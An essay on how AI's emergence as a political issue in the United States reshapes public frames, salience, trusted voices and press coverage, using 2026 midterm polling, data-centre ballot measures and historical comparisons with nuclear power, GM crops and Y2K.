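# How the public debate about AI changes once AI becomes a major political issue

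## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of wide public argument after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use. Before then, the people arguing about what advanced AI might do to society were mostly researchers, executives and a few policy specialists. By mid-2026, AI was an issue in American elections. That June, Emily Birnbaum and Bill Allison reported in Bloomberg that the AI industry had pledged $275 million to that year's campaigns, and described voters who blamed AI for their electricity bills and feared for their jobs.

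Once voters and officials treat AI as a major issue, how does that change the stories people tell about it, the terms in which they argue over it, and whom they believe? Nuclear power and genetically modified crops also went from specialist subjects to political issues.

### Why people ask

The people who press this question hardest are those who worry about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Their arguments developed in a small field called AI safety, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes how the field worked for years through long blog posts and closed-door meetings, partly because its members feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they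 thought dangerous.

People worried about how a mass audience distorts such arguments before the present debate began. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan argued in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* that mass media and heated exchanges on Twitter strip ideas of their context, while long conversations and conferences keep more of it. His main example was "earning to give", the advice that some people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate more. Its proponents had explained the idea in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, but the press ran it under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Convergence Analysis, a research group, generalised the point in a February 2020 post on "memetic downside risks". It expected ideas to tend to become simpler, more striking and more useful, or just seemingly more useful, as people pass them on. In its partly hypothetical AI example,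 a researcher gives careful reasons to think about existential risk, but the newspaper version that spreads furthest has a picture of the Terminator, a headline about extinction within twenty years and none of the researcher's proposals.

Other people may also take over an argument. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement needs simple, fixed demands, whereas the measures that would reduce the danger change as the technology does. He argued that a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been stuck with an unworkable demand, and that people who had joined out of anger at technology companies or concern for the environment would then set its direction. His later essay *Seductive Salience* extended the argument to politics at large, predicting that once job losses from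 AI become a live issue, people will blame AI for unemployment from any source. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that public health was once politically neutral and now arouses bitter political hostility. If the same happened to AI safety, it warns, the worst outcome would be one party opposing safety measures completely.

Some people in this circle oppose keeping the subject quiet. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whoever organises and takes part will shape the law. Transformer also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. If the poll is right, the specialists' argument may have little public standing to lose.

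The evidence for the worry is thin so far. Earning to give is a single case, which Vaughan picked after it had gone wrong, and Convergence Analysis itself described many of its claims as speculative. Leicht can point to real politicians, especially Senator Bernie Sanders, who now advocates a pause in AI development. But Leicht also thinks Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have adopted some anti-AI position without help from the safety field, so it is hard to tell how much the specialists' publicity changed.

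### Salience and frames

Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they rank problems, vote or decide what to work on. It differs from opinion, since a voter can strongly dislike AI and still vote based on food prices. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, drew this distinction in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (March 2026). Only 26 percent of voters in one poll viewed AI positively, yet he expected AI to be "background music" that amplified economic anxieties without dominating the campaign.

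A frame is a way of presenting an issue that says what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. The usual source for the idea is Entman (1993), in *Framing*, who added moral judgement as a fourth element and noted that a given text may contain only some of the four. His example was American news during the cold war. Reporters presented a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. (Entman also uses "salience", but for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience, which is a narrower thing than the weight of a whole issue.)

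AI data centres are warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. Here are three ways to frame the plain sentence "Companies are building more and larger AI data centres".

| Frame | The sentence | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | "Tech billionaires are building AI data centres, and your family is paying for the power." | The companies, and the politicians who indulge them | Charge data centres more |
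| Economic growth | "America is building the data centres its next boom depends on, and state rules are slowing it down." | State legislators | A light national standard and faster permits |
| Existential risk | "Companies are building data centres for AI systems that nobody knows how to control." | Executives who are racing one another | Halt the race, by treaty if possible |

People have campaigned on each of these. GZERO Media reports that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after saying that data centres should "pay their fair share" for electricity. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors, campaigns for the light national standard. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In March 2026, protesters outside the San Francisco office of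 the AI company Anthropic called for the race to stop.

All three speakers in the table could be telling the truth. They agree that the data centres are going up, and a person could accept all three sentences, though hardly all three remedies with equal urgency. A true figure does not settle which frame to use either. According to GZERO Media, American electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025 and data centres accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in demand. Those figures help the speaker who talks about bills, but they do not show how much of the price rise data centres caused, or whether anyone can control the systems inside.

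Wording can change which option people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which 72 percent of subjects chose a disease programme when told it would save 200 of 600 people, and 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die under it. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that the frame influenced readers, who bring their own settled ideas.

### Memes, and an objection to them

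A meme is an idea, phrase or story that spreads from person to person. The same words can be both a frame and a meme. Researchers who study them as a frame look at how they assign blame and suggest a remedy, while those who study them as a meme look at who repeats them, how often, and which rival ideas people stop repeating. A meme can spread whether or not it is true. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, and GZERO Media observed that this prediction now circulates in politics, accurate or not. The "memetic landscape" of AI is the memes about AI in circulation and how widely each has spread compared with the others.

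The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to name a unit of cultural transmission. He shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root for imitation, so that it would sound like "gene". His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and clothes fashions. He reasoned that some memes, like some genes, are more successful than others, depending on how long a copy lasts, how many copies people make and how accurate the copies are. People have limited time and attention, so an idea that takes up more of either leaves less for its rivals. Dawkins attributed the success of the idea of God to its "great psychological appeal", an explanation that does not depend on whether God exists. He also distinguished quick spread from long survival. Popular songs and stiletto heels do well for a season, while Jewish religious law has lasted for thousands of years, largely because people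 wrote it down.

He admitted to being on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. Scientists who pass on an idea usually alter it, as he had altered other people's ideas in his own book. He therefore defined the meme as the core of an idea, shared by everyone who understands it, and left individual variations out of the definition.

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks the problem is deeper. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argued that very similar items can be linked by an unbroken causal chain without being a case of memetic inheritance. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he gave his own account of communication, which he said is "not a xerox machine". A speaker's words are evidence of what the speaker means, and the listener combines that evidence with background knowledge and present interests to build a thought of his or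 her own. Similarly, a cook who has watched someone make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce each gesture. The changes are therefore not copying errors, because people weren't trying to copy exactly.

Sperber argues that songs, recipes and ideologies stay recognisable for generations because people's reconstructions of them tend towards the same forms. He calls these forms cultural attractors, and human minds in a given setting find them easy to arrive at. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) granted that researchers have made substantial progress by modelling culture as selection among variants, but argued that such models set aside how people reconstruct what they learn, which may be critical.

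This disagreement matters to a specialist with an argument about AI. If ideas spread by copying, the specialist can reduce distortion by stating the argument better and using a more faithful channel, which is roughly what Vaughan recommended. If Sperber is right, even a perfectly faithful channel will not be enough, because a listener who already distrusts billionaires will tend to turn an argument about uncontrollable machines into one about uncontrollable billionaires. Sperber's account is the better one for complicated arguments, but people do repeat slogans word for word, whatever they take them to mean. "Meme" is still a useful label for things that spread, as long as readers do not take it to imply faithful copying.

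### Who speaks, and to whom

Trusted voices are the people and institutions whose word on an issue the public or officials accept. Expertise alone does not make someone a trusted voice. Birnbaum and Allison report that graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he brought up AI in a commencement speech. Their report on the American elections also cites a 43,000-word text by Pope Leo XIV, who comes from outside the technology industry, urging governments and industry to keep AI from "dominating humanity".

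A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about what to think on an issue. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, supporters of the German Greens and of the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of moderation of AI systems, including measures for safety and against bias. The researchers attribute this to party cues, because the pattern matched what leaders of those parties were saying. This is plausible, but a survey of this kind cannot rule out that people with such views had already chosen those parties.

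"The public debate" is also too coarse because it lumps together voters, elected politicians and officials in ministries and agencies. These groups can take up an issue at different times. Voters notice bills and job advertisements. Politicians look for issues that suit the case they already make, and Leicht points out that they often make an issue more prominent themselves. Officials may work on a subject for years while hardly any voters think about it.

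Policymakers' and the public's views sometimes shift together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local policymakers' support for regulating AI rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, as public concern also rose. Republican policymakers were less supportive than Democratic ones, but by 2023 a majority of them also backed government regulation. Two survey rounds are not enough to establish whether policymakers were following the public or the public was following them.

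Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces how national governments' international meetings on AI focused first on safety, in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and then on economic opportunity, in Paris in 2025. American voters did not make the same shift. In polling that GZERO Media cites, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Summit texts record what leaders chose to emphasise, and their officials may have held different views in private.

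People can also start paying attention to AI without accepting the specialists' conclusions. Leicht made that complaint about world leaders in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. The head of a think tank made it again in 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will*, and argued that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had created a brief period of attention but policymakers were worrying about the wrong risks. The writer tells readers to allow for the fact that persuading policymakers is the think tank's job.

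### The debate from late 2022 to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, wrote in *TIME* that he expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit.
- January 2024: Voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.
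- May 2024: Governments met again at the AI Seoul Summit.
- February 2025: France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Later that month President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up the building of data centres.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
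- November 2025: Spanberger won the Virginia governor's race.
- February 2026: Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley, according to Transformer.
- March 2026: Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
- May 2026: Illinois state senators voted for a bill that would require outside audits of AI developers.
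- June 2026: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had promoted AI safety laws, lost a congressional primary in Manhattan in which, by Birnbaum and Allison's figures, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against him and a rival group over $15 million for him.
- 3 November 2026: Americans voted in the midterm elections.

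## How attention rises, and what remains when it falls

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs asked whether the public's new interest in pollution would last long enough for anyone to do much about it. His essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage pattern that he saw in most domestic problems and called the issue-attention cycle.

1. Before the public notices. A bad condition exists and some specialists or interest groups are alarmed about it, but most people pay no attention. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this stage than by the time the public took an interest.
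2. Alarmed discovery. Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make people suddenly aware of the problem. They are also optimistic, and expect society to solve it fairly soon if it tries.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Drivers, for example, cause the smog they complain about.
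4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually reaching its own moment of discovery.
5. After the peak. The problem gets much less attention, with occasional revivals. But the agencies, programmes and laws that people set up in the meantime usually survive and go on having some effect.

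So attention can fall a long way without policy going back to where it started.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the whole cycle if most people did not suffer much from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it was not exciting enough in itself to stay on television. AI fits this description only in part. Few people live beside a data centre, and the companies that build them are powerful. But nearly everyone pays an electricity bill, and developers keep releasing new systems for reporters to write about. Downs expected interest in pollution to fade more slowly than interest in most problems because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, and the same reasoning would apply to AI. However, he offered no measurements or dates, and his cycle is hard to prove wrong because it allows for revivals at the end.

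### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that the officials, groups and experts who routinely make policy in one area, such as education or energy, can work for years with little outside interference. They called such a group a policy subsystem. Policy hardly changes during those years. When attention surges, outsiders break in, policy changes quickly, and the changes last.

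A subsystem depends on its policy image, which is how people generally understand the subject, and on its venue, which is the institution with the authority to decide. As long as people see a technology as progress, they are happy to leave it to the engineers and the agency that works with them. Opponents who keep losing in that agency look for another venue, perhaps a court or a different committee of Congress, and present a less favorable image of the technology there. If the new venue takes the matter up, its hearings give reporters criticism to publish. The image gets worse, more institutions see a reason to step in, and their involvement produces more criticism.

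Their main case was American nuclear power. In the 1950s one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated reactors, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, and most press coverage was friendly. From the late 1960s dissenting scientists and environmental groups took their objections to licensing hearings, the courts and other committees. Baumgartner and Jones classified decades of magazine articles by tone and counted congressional hearings. They found that coverage turned hostile as new committees got involved. Congress split up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. After 1978 American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Nuclear power's changed image was not the only cause, because reactors had also become very expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

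Something similar has happened with American data centres in much less time. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and voters overturned every one by about 80 percent, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) includes Wilmington among dozens of cases tracked on election night. The residents had moved the decision from the council to the electorate, which is the kind of venue change Baumgartner and Jones described.

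The image of data centres also worsened. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts, which went from mostly positive about data centres in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026, with complaints about electricity costs, land, water and the lack of jobs. As recently as September 2025, 44 percent of Americans would have welcomed a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). After winning in Ohio's towns, opponents are now campaigning statewide. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, which seeks limits on data centres, is collecting signatures to prohibit large ones in the state constitution.

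### What events do

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, adds that the harm falls on a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time, so officials cannot manage the news in advance. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had failed for well over a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law, and it passed one in August 1990.

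Birkland found that an event has the most effect when an organised group is ready to explain it and has a proposal prepared. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better building standards. Hurricanes did at least as much damage but had fewer such advocates, and officials mostly talked about relief. An event's effect also depends on its timing. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the most famous accident in American nuclear history, came in March 1979, after orders for new reactors had stopped. It confirmed a bad image that opponents had spent ten years building.

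It is hard to name one national event behind the reaction against data centres in 2026. Local opposition usually starts with a proposal. Barry Blankenship told WVXU that he began leading a resistance group in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home. Trenton's voters later banned data centres above 25 megawatts, with 80 percent in favour. To the neighbours, a planning notice has much of what Birkland describes, because it arrives suddenly, it threatens one place, and everyone there finds out together. A few hundred such notices can create a national issue without a national accident. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) quotes Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University as saying that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

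### How much AI weighed with American voters

Depending on whom you ask, somewhere between 1 and 56 percent of American voters cared a lot about AI in the 2026 midterms.

The high figures come from questions that ask people to rate the issue. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC News's exit poll 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Lundry reports that about one in four voters in the Associated Press's voter poll called them crucial.

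In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, taken from 8 to 12 October, 1,119 adults could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes, 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war in Iran and 35 percent AI.

The low figures come from questions that make people choose among issues. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and 3 percent named it first or second. A month later, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts what Congress should make its top priority, and 1 percent picked AI. In an October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), 3 percent named AI data centres as the most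 important issue. After the election, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the remark without the question wording or sample size, so his figure deserves less weight than the others, though it agrees with them.

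| When in 2026 | Question | Subject | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Biggest issue facing the country | AI | 1% | Puck |
| May | Top priority for Congress | AI | 1% | Navigator Research |
| October | Among the most important issues in your vote | AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
| October | Extremely important to your vote | Data-centre construction | 30% | EconoTimes |
| October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres | 3% | Reason |
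| Late October | Most important issue in your vote | Data centres | 3% | Lundry |
| Election | Crucial or major factor in your vote | AI and data centres | 56% | Lundry |
| After the election | What drove your vote | AI | 1% | Mills |

Candidates gave AI more attention than polls that ask people to choose one issue would have suggested. The Washington Post examined the websites of the 1,200 campaigns still running on 10 August. Hundreds of candidates for the Senate, the House or a governorship had a stated position on AI or data centres, and AI was an issue in nearly 40 percent of races, according to *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見 關注度勝以色列、種族主義*, a summary in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal. More candidates' sites discussed AI than Israel, manufacturing or racism.

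Candidates may have taken up AI before Washington did. In the spring, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6 percent included AI or data centres, against 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Judging by the polls that ask voters to choose one issue, the staff guessed quite well. But a campaign website has room for twenty positions, so a candidate can add one about data centres without dropping another.

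### Why the measures disagree

Respondents can also rate many issues as important at once. In the NBC exit poll, according to Lundry's figures, 90 percent of voters called government corruption crucial or major, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement and 56 percent AI and data centres. Those shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter gave high ratings to nearly four of the five issues. When voters can choose only one issue, the shares can add up to no more than 100 percent. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump* reports that in the Associated Press's voter poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, although a quarter of voters in the same poll called AI data centres crucial.

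The wording of a rating question can also inflate the answer. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced them. Lundry attributes the 24-point gap to wording alone. People asked how much something mattered tend to give it some credit, but many say it didn't matter if they get the chance. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in a low number, which is a reason to be careful with the 3 percent in the table, but random assignment makes the difference between the two halves much harder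 to dismiss.

The polls also covered different subjects, since "AI" includes chatbots, job losses and existential risk, while a data centre is a large building with a power line. The two opinions are related. CBS News found that the people who think AI does more harm than good are also the ones who oppose a local data centre. But *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, in Talking Points Memo, reports an August survey in which people explained their opposition in their own words, and only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills.

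TrueDot's survey put higher electricity bills first, at 23 percent. Lundry relies on that result when he argues that this was an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. The August answers suggest that the bill is less dominant when people choose their own words, though the two surveys differ in other ways as well. (Why data centres in particular drew so much of the anger has to do with older quarrels about big companies and land.)

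Reason draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same numbers. It argues that 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024, and that voters worried about their electricity bills may well answer "cost of living" when a pollster lets them pick only one issue. The choose-one figures therefore probably understate concern about data centres. Reason also reports that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which counts against its own case. It suggests this happened because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so nobody could stand out by opposing them. That may be right, but Democrats in difficult races may also have been quicker to try a new issue.

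These polls are consistent with one another. In November 2026, AI was a secondary concern for roughly a third to a half of American voters and the main concern of very few. None of the polls shows how people would have voted if AI had never come up.

Opposition to a local data centre is a separate measure, and published figures for it vary. In both the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 percent of voters opposed one in their community. American networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so these may not be independent results. Opposition was 72 percent among adults in a September Quinnipiac University poll and 65 percent in the August survey in Talking Points Memo. Opposition may have grown over those months, but midterm voters also differ from adults in general. It is best to take any figure from the pollster or broadcaster and to give its date and the group it covers.

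### What the votes on data centres measured

On 3 November, the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres. This count comes from Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections, and is reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Lundry found 47 measures on the same day, 46 of which went against data centres. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives the same totals by coincidence, since it covers the whole year up to 13 November and adds six earlier contests to Ballotpedia's 41.

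Most of the votes were not close. Lundry puts the median share for restriction at about 77 percent, and the total at 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. The margin depended on the question:

| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on wanting data centres locally | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on any size | 4 | 78% |
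| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rule of procedure that never mentions data centres | 5 | 51% |

The only exception, Harwood in North Dakota, belongs in the bottom row. About 75 percent of its 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. They may not have been thinking about data centres.

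People are also more opposed to data centres closer to home. In a Stockton University poll of people in New Jersey, 40 percent supported data centres across the nation and 40 percent opposed them. Opposition rose to 52 percent for data centres in New Jersey and 65 percent for data centres in their own towns.

So the 40 victories are good evidence of which side people took, but rather poor evidence of salience. A ballot question presents voters with one subject when they have already come to vote for other things, and they don't have to weigh it against grocery prices or the war. The towns were not a random sample either, because most of these questions reached the ballot where somebody had already organised. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents submitted 425 signatures for each of two referendums on bonds for data centres, McCauley reports. Those signatures measure intensity in a small group,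 which can matter more to a town council than the mild concern of half the country.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably passed to people who ate infected beef. Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first American shipments of genetically modified (GM) soybeans arrived at European ports, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans, and Greenpeace organised protests against them. Europeans already had a strong reason to distrust official assurances about food, even though mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

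In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize over the objections of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a researcher in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments, and his institute suspended him. The story drew far more attention in February 1999, when other scientists defended him. A Royal Society review later that year judged the work flawed. By then British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. Support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999, according to surveys for the European Commission.

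The European Union authorised no new GM crop between late 1998 and May 2004, although no law required the halt. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block authorisations until the Union had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The Union then adopted a directive in 2001 that tightened the assessment of environmental risks, and two regulations in 2003 that required approval before sale, records at each step of the supply chain, and a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient was GM. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules but did not overturn the approval system itself.

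British press coverage of GM crops had peaked in 1999, but the EU's rules remained in place for decades. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a maize approved in 1998, and they grow it mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU gave member governments a new right to ban cultivation, and more than half used it. The Commission did not propose relaxing the rules for some plants made with newer gene-editing techniques until July 2023. American farmers meanwhile planted GM varieties on most of their soybean and maize land, so the technology alone cannot explain what happened in Europe.

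Baumgartner and Jones's account fits this episode well. The image of GM crops shifted from industrial progress to unsafe food, and decisions moved from experts and Commission officials to environment ministers, national governments and supermarket buyers. Each of these groups gave the others a reason to act. Once the rules existed, a company that wanted to sell a new crop needed governments to vote for it, and a minister who abstained faced no penalty.

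The rules may also have survived because opinion stayed negative after people stopped thinking about the subject. In the Commission's 2010 survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. A government that tried to repeal the rules would have risked reviving the argument. The case therefore shows only that rules can last without attention while the public still supports them.

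### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. Specialists had long warned about this. The consultant Peter de Jager published *Doomsday 2000* in the trade newspaper Computerworld in 1993. By the late 1990s governments took the warnings seriously. President Bill Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate repairs, and that October Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about their readiness. Britain funded a campaign for businesses. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending at about $100 billion.

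Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American intelligence agencies lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But planes kept flying and the power stayed on. Many people concluded that the experts had made up the danger, and "Y2K" became shorthand for a false alarm.

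Sceptics of the year 2000 software repairs reasonably pointed out that Italy and several other countries had started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had already developed for American and British customers. The US Senate committee that had followed the problem called its final report *Crisis Averted*. Both sides are probably right about some of the spending, but nobody can tell how much because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

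The comparison with GM crops shows that governments can take a warning seriously without building anything that lasts. They took the Year 2000 problem more seriously than GM food, but it had a fixed date and a known repair, and hardly anyone opposed the work because companies with faulty software wanted it fixed. President Clinton's Year 2000 council closed after the date passed. GM companies kept proposing new crops, so governments needed a permanent procedure for deciding whether to approve them.

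AI resembles GM crops in that developers keep releasing new models and no date will settle whether they are safe. But people who warn about existential risk face the same difficulty as the specialists who worked on the Year 2000 computer bug. If precautions work, the public sees an expensive effort and no disaster, and may trust the next warning less.

### What the ballot measures leave in place

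Some of the measures American voters adopted in 2026 will outlast the public interest that produced them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* tells developers that rules passed by voters can be more durable than a council's ordinances. Of the 27 measures that Bonatesta lists as approved, 17 are full or partial bans. Two more require a public vote before certain projects can go ahead, so the subject will come up again whenever a developer proposes one. Others are much weaker. Three in Maine are six-month moratoriums, and two in Illinois only express an opinion.

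Many of the data centre bans apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects most of those with permits to go ahead. Early market commentary cited by National Law Review suggests that data centres already in operation are becoming more valuable, because the new limits make competing centres slower and harder to build. If so, their owners would have little reason to campaign for repeal.

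All the approved measures deal with where companies may build, how much power and water they may use, who must consent, or what developers owe the town. None of them limits the AI systems a company can train or run in a permitted building. If public attention moved on, these local rules would give nobody the power to inspect those systems.

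## How news coverage changes when politics reporters take up the story

Baumgartner and Jones found that coverage of nuclear power turned hostile as new congressional committees got involved. This may be partly because large newspapers have separate desks for science, business and politics, and reporters on each desk look for different things in a story. When coverage of a technology moves to another desk, readers may learn different things about it even if the technology hasn't changed.

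### How a story changes desks

Nisbet and Huge (2006) explain this change in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. They build on a pattern Baumgartner and Jones described, in which a small circle of officials, experts and companies controls a subject until its opponents take the dispute elsewhere. These insiders keep to technical language, which doesn't attract outsiders. At this stage, science writers cover the research and business reporters cover the companies, mostly in response to routine events such as a journal article or a merger.

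Opponents talk about ethics and danger when they want Congress or the White House to intervene. Once elected politicians are fighting over the subject, editors assign political reporters to it. These reporters specialise in political contests, so they write about who is ahead, who is lobbying and what each side will try next. Nisbet and Huge call this the strategy frame.

The number of articles also rises. Newspapers employ more political reporters than science writers and give politics more space, and a political fight makes a better story because it usually ends in a vote. Moral arguments mostly go to the opinion pages, where outside contributors can make them without the newspaper seeming to take sides. When politicians agree on something, they leave the details to an agency and the specialists take over again.

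Political reporters cover most subjects in terms of politics and tactics. Nisbet, writing on Big Think, cites a Pew analysis of news coverage of the American presidential campaign in early 2007, in which 63 percent of stories had this focus.

In 2005, as school boards and courts took up challenges to the teaching of evolution, Nisbet and the journalist Chris Mooney argued that the subject was passing from science reporters to political pages, opinion pages and television news. According to the National Center for Science Education's *"Undoing Darwin" in Columbia Journalism Review*, they thought these outlets played down the strength of the scientific case. A passage from their essay, reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Fair and Balanced* (2005), describes a dispute inside the Washington Post, where the science desk protested in an internal memo that a Post article had reduced evolution to "dueling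 talking heads". The Post's ombudsman called the article smart and revealing, but graded it "incomplete".

GetReligion's *CJR* (2005) objected that Mooney and Nisbet were asking journalists to abandon the promise of fair coverage for both sides. The objection is weak for evolution, which almost no biologist disputes, but stronger for AI, because researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A reporter who quotes two of them with opposite views may be describing the field accurately. The more likely problem is that the story leaves out the reasons for their views.

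### Stem cells and genetically modified crops

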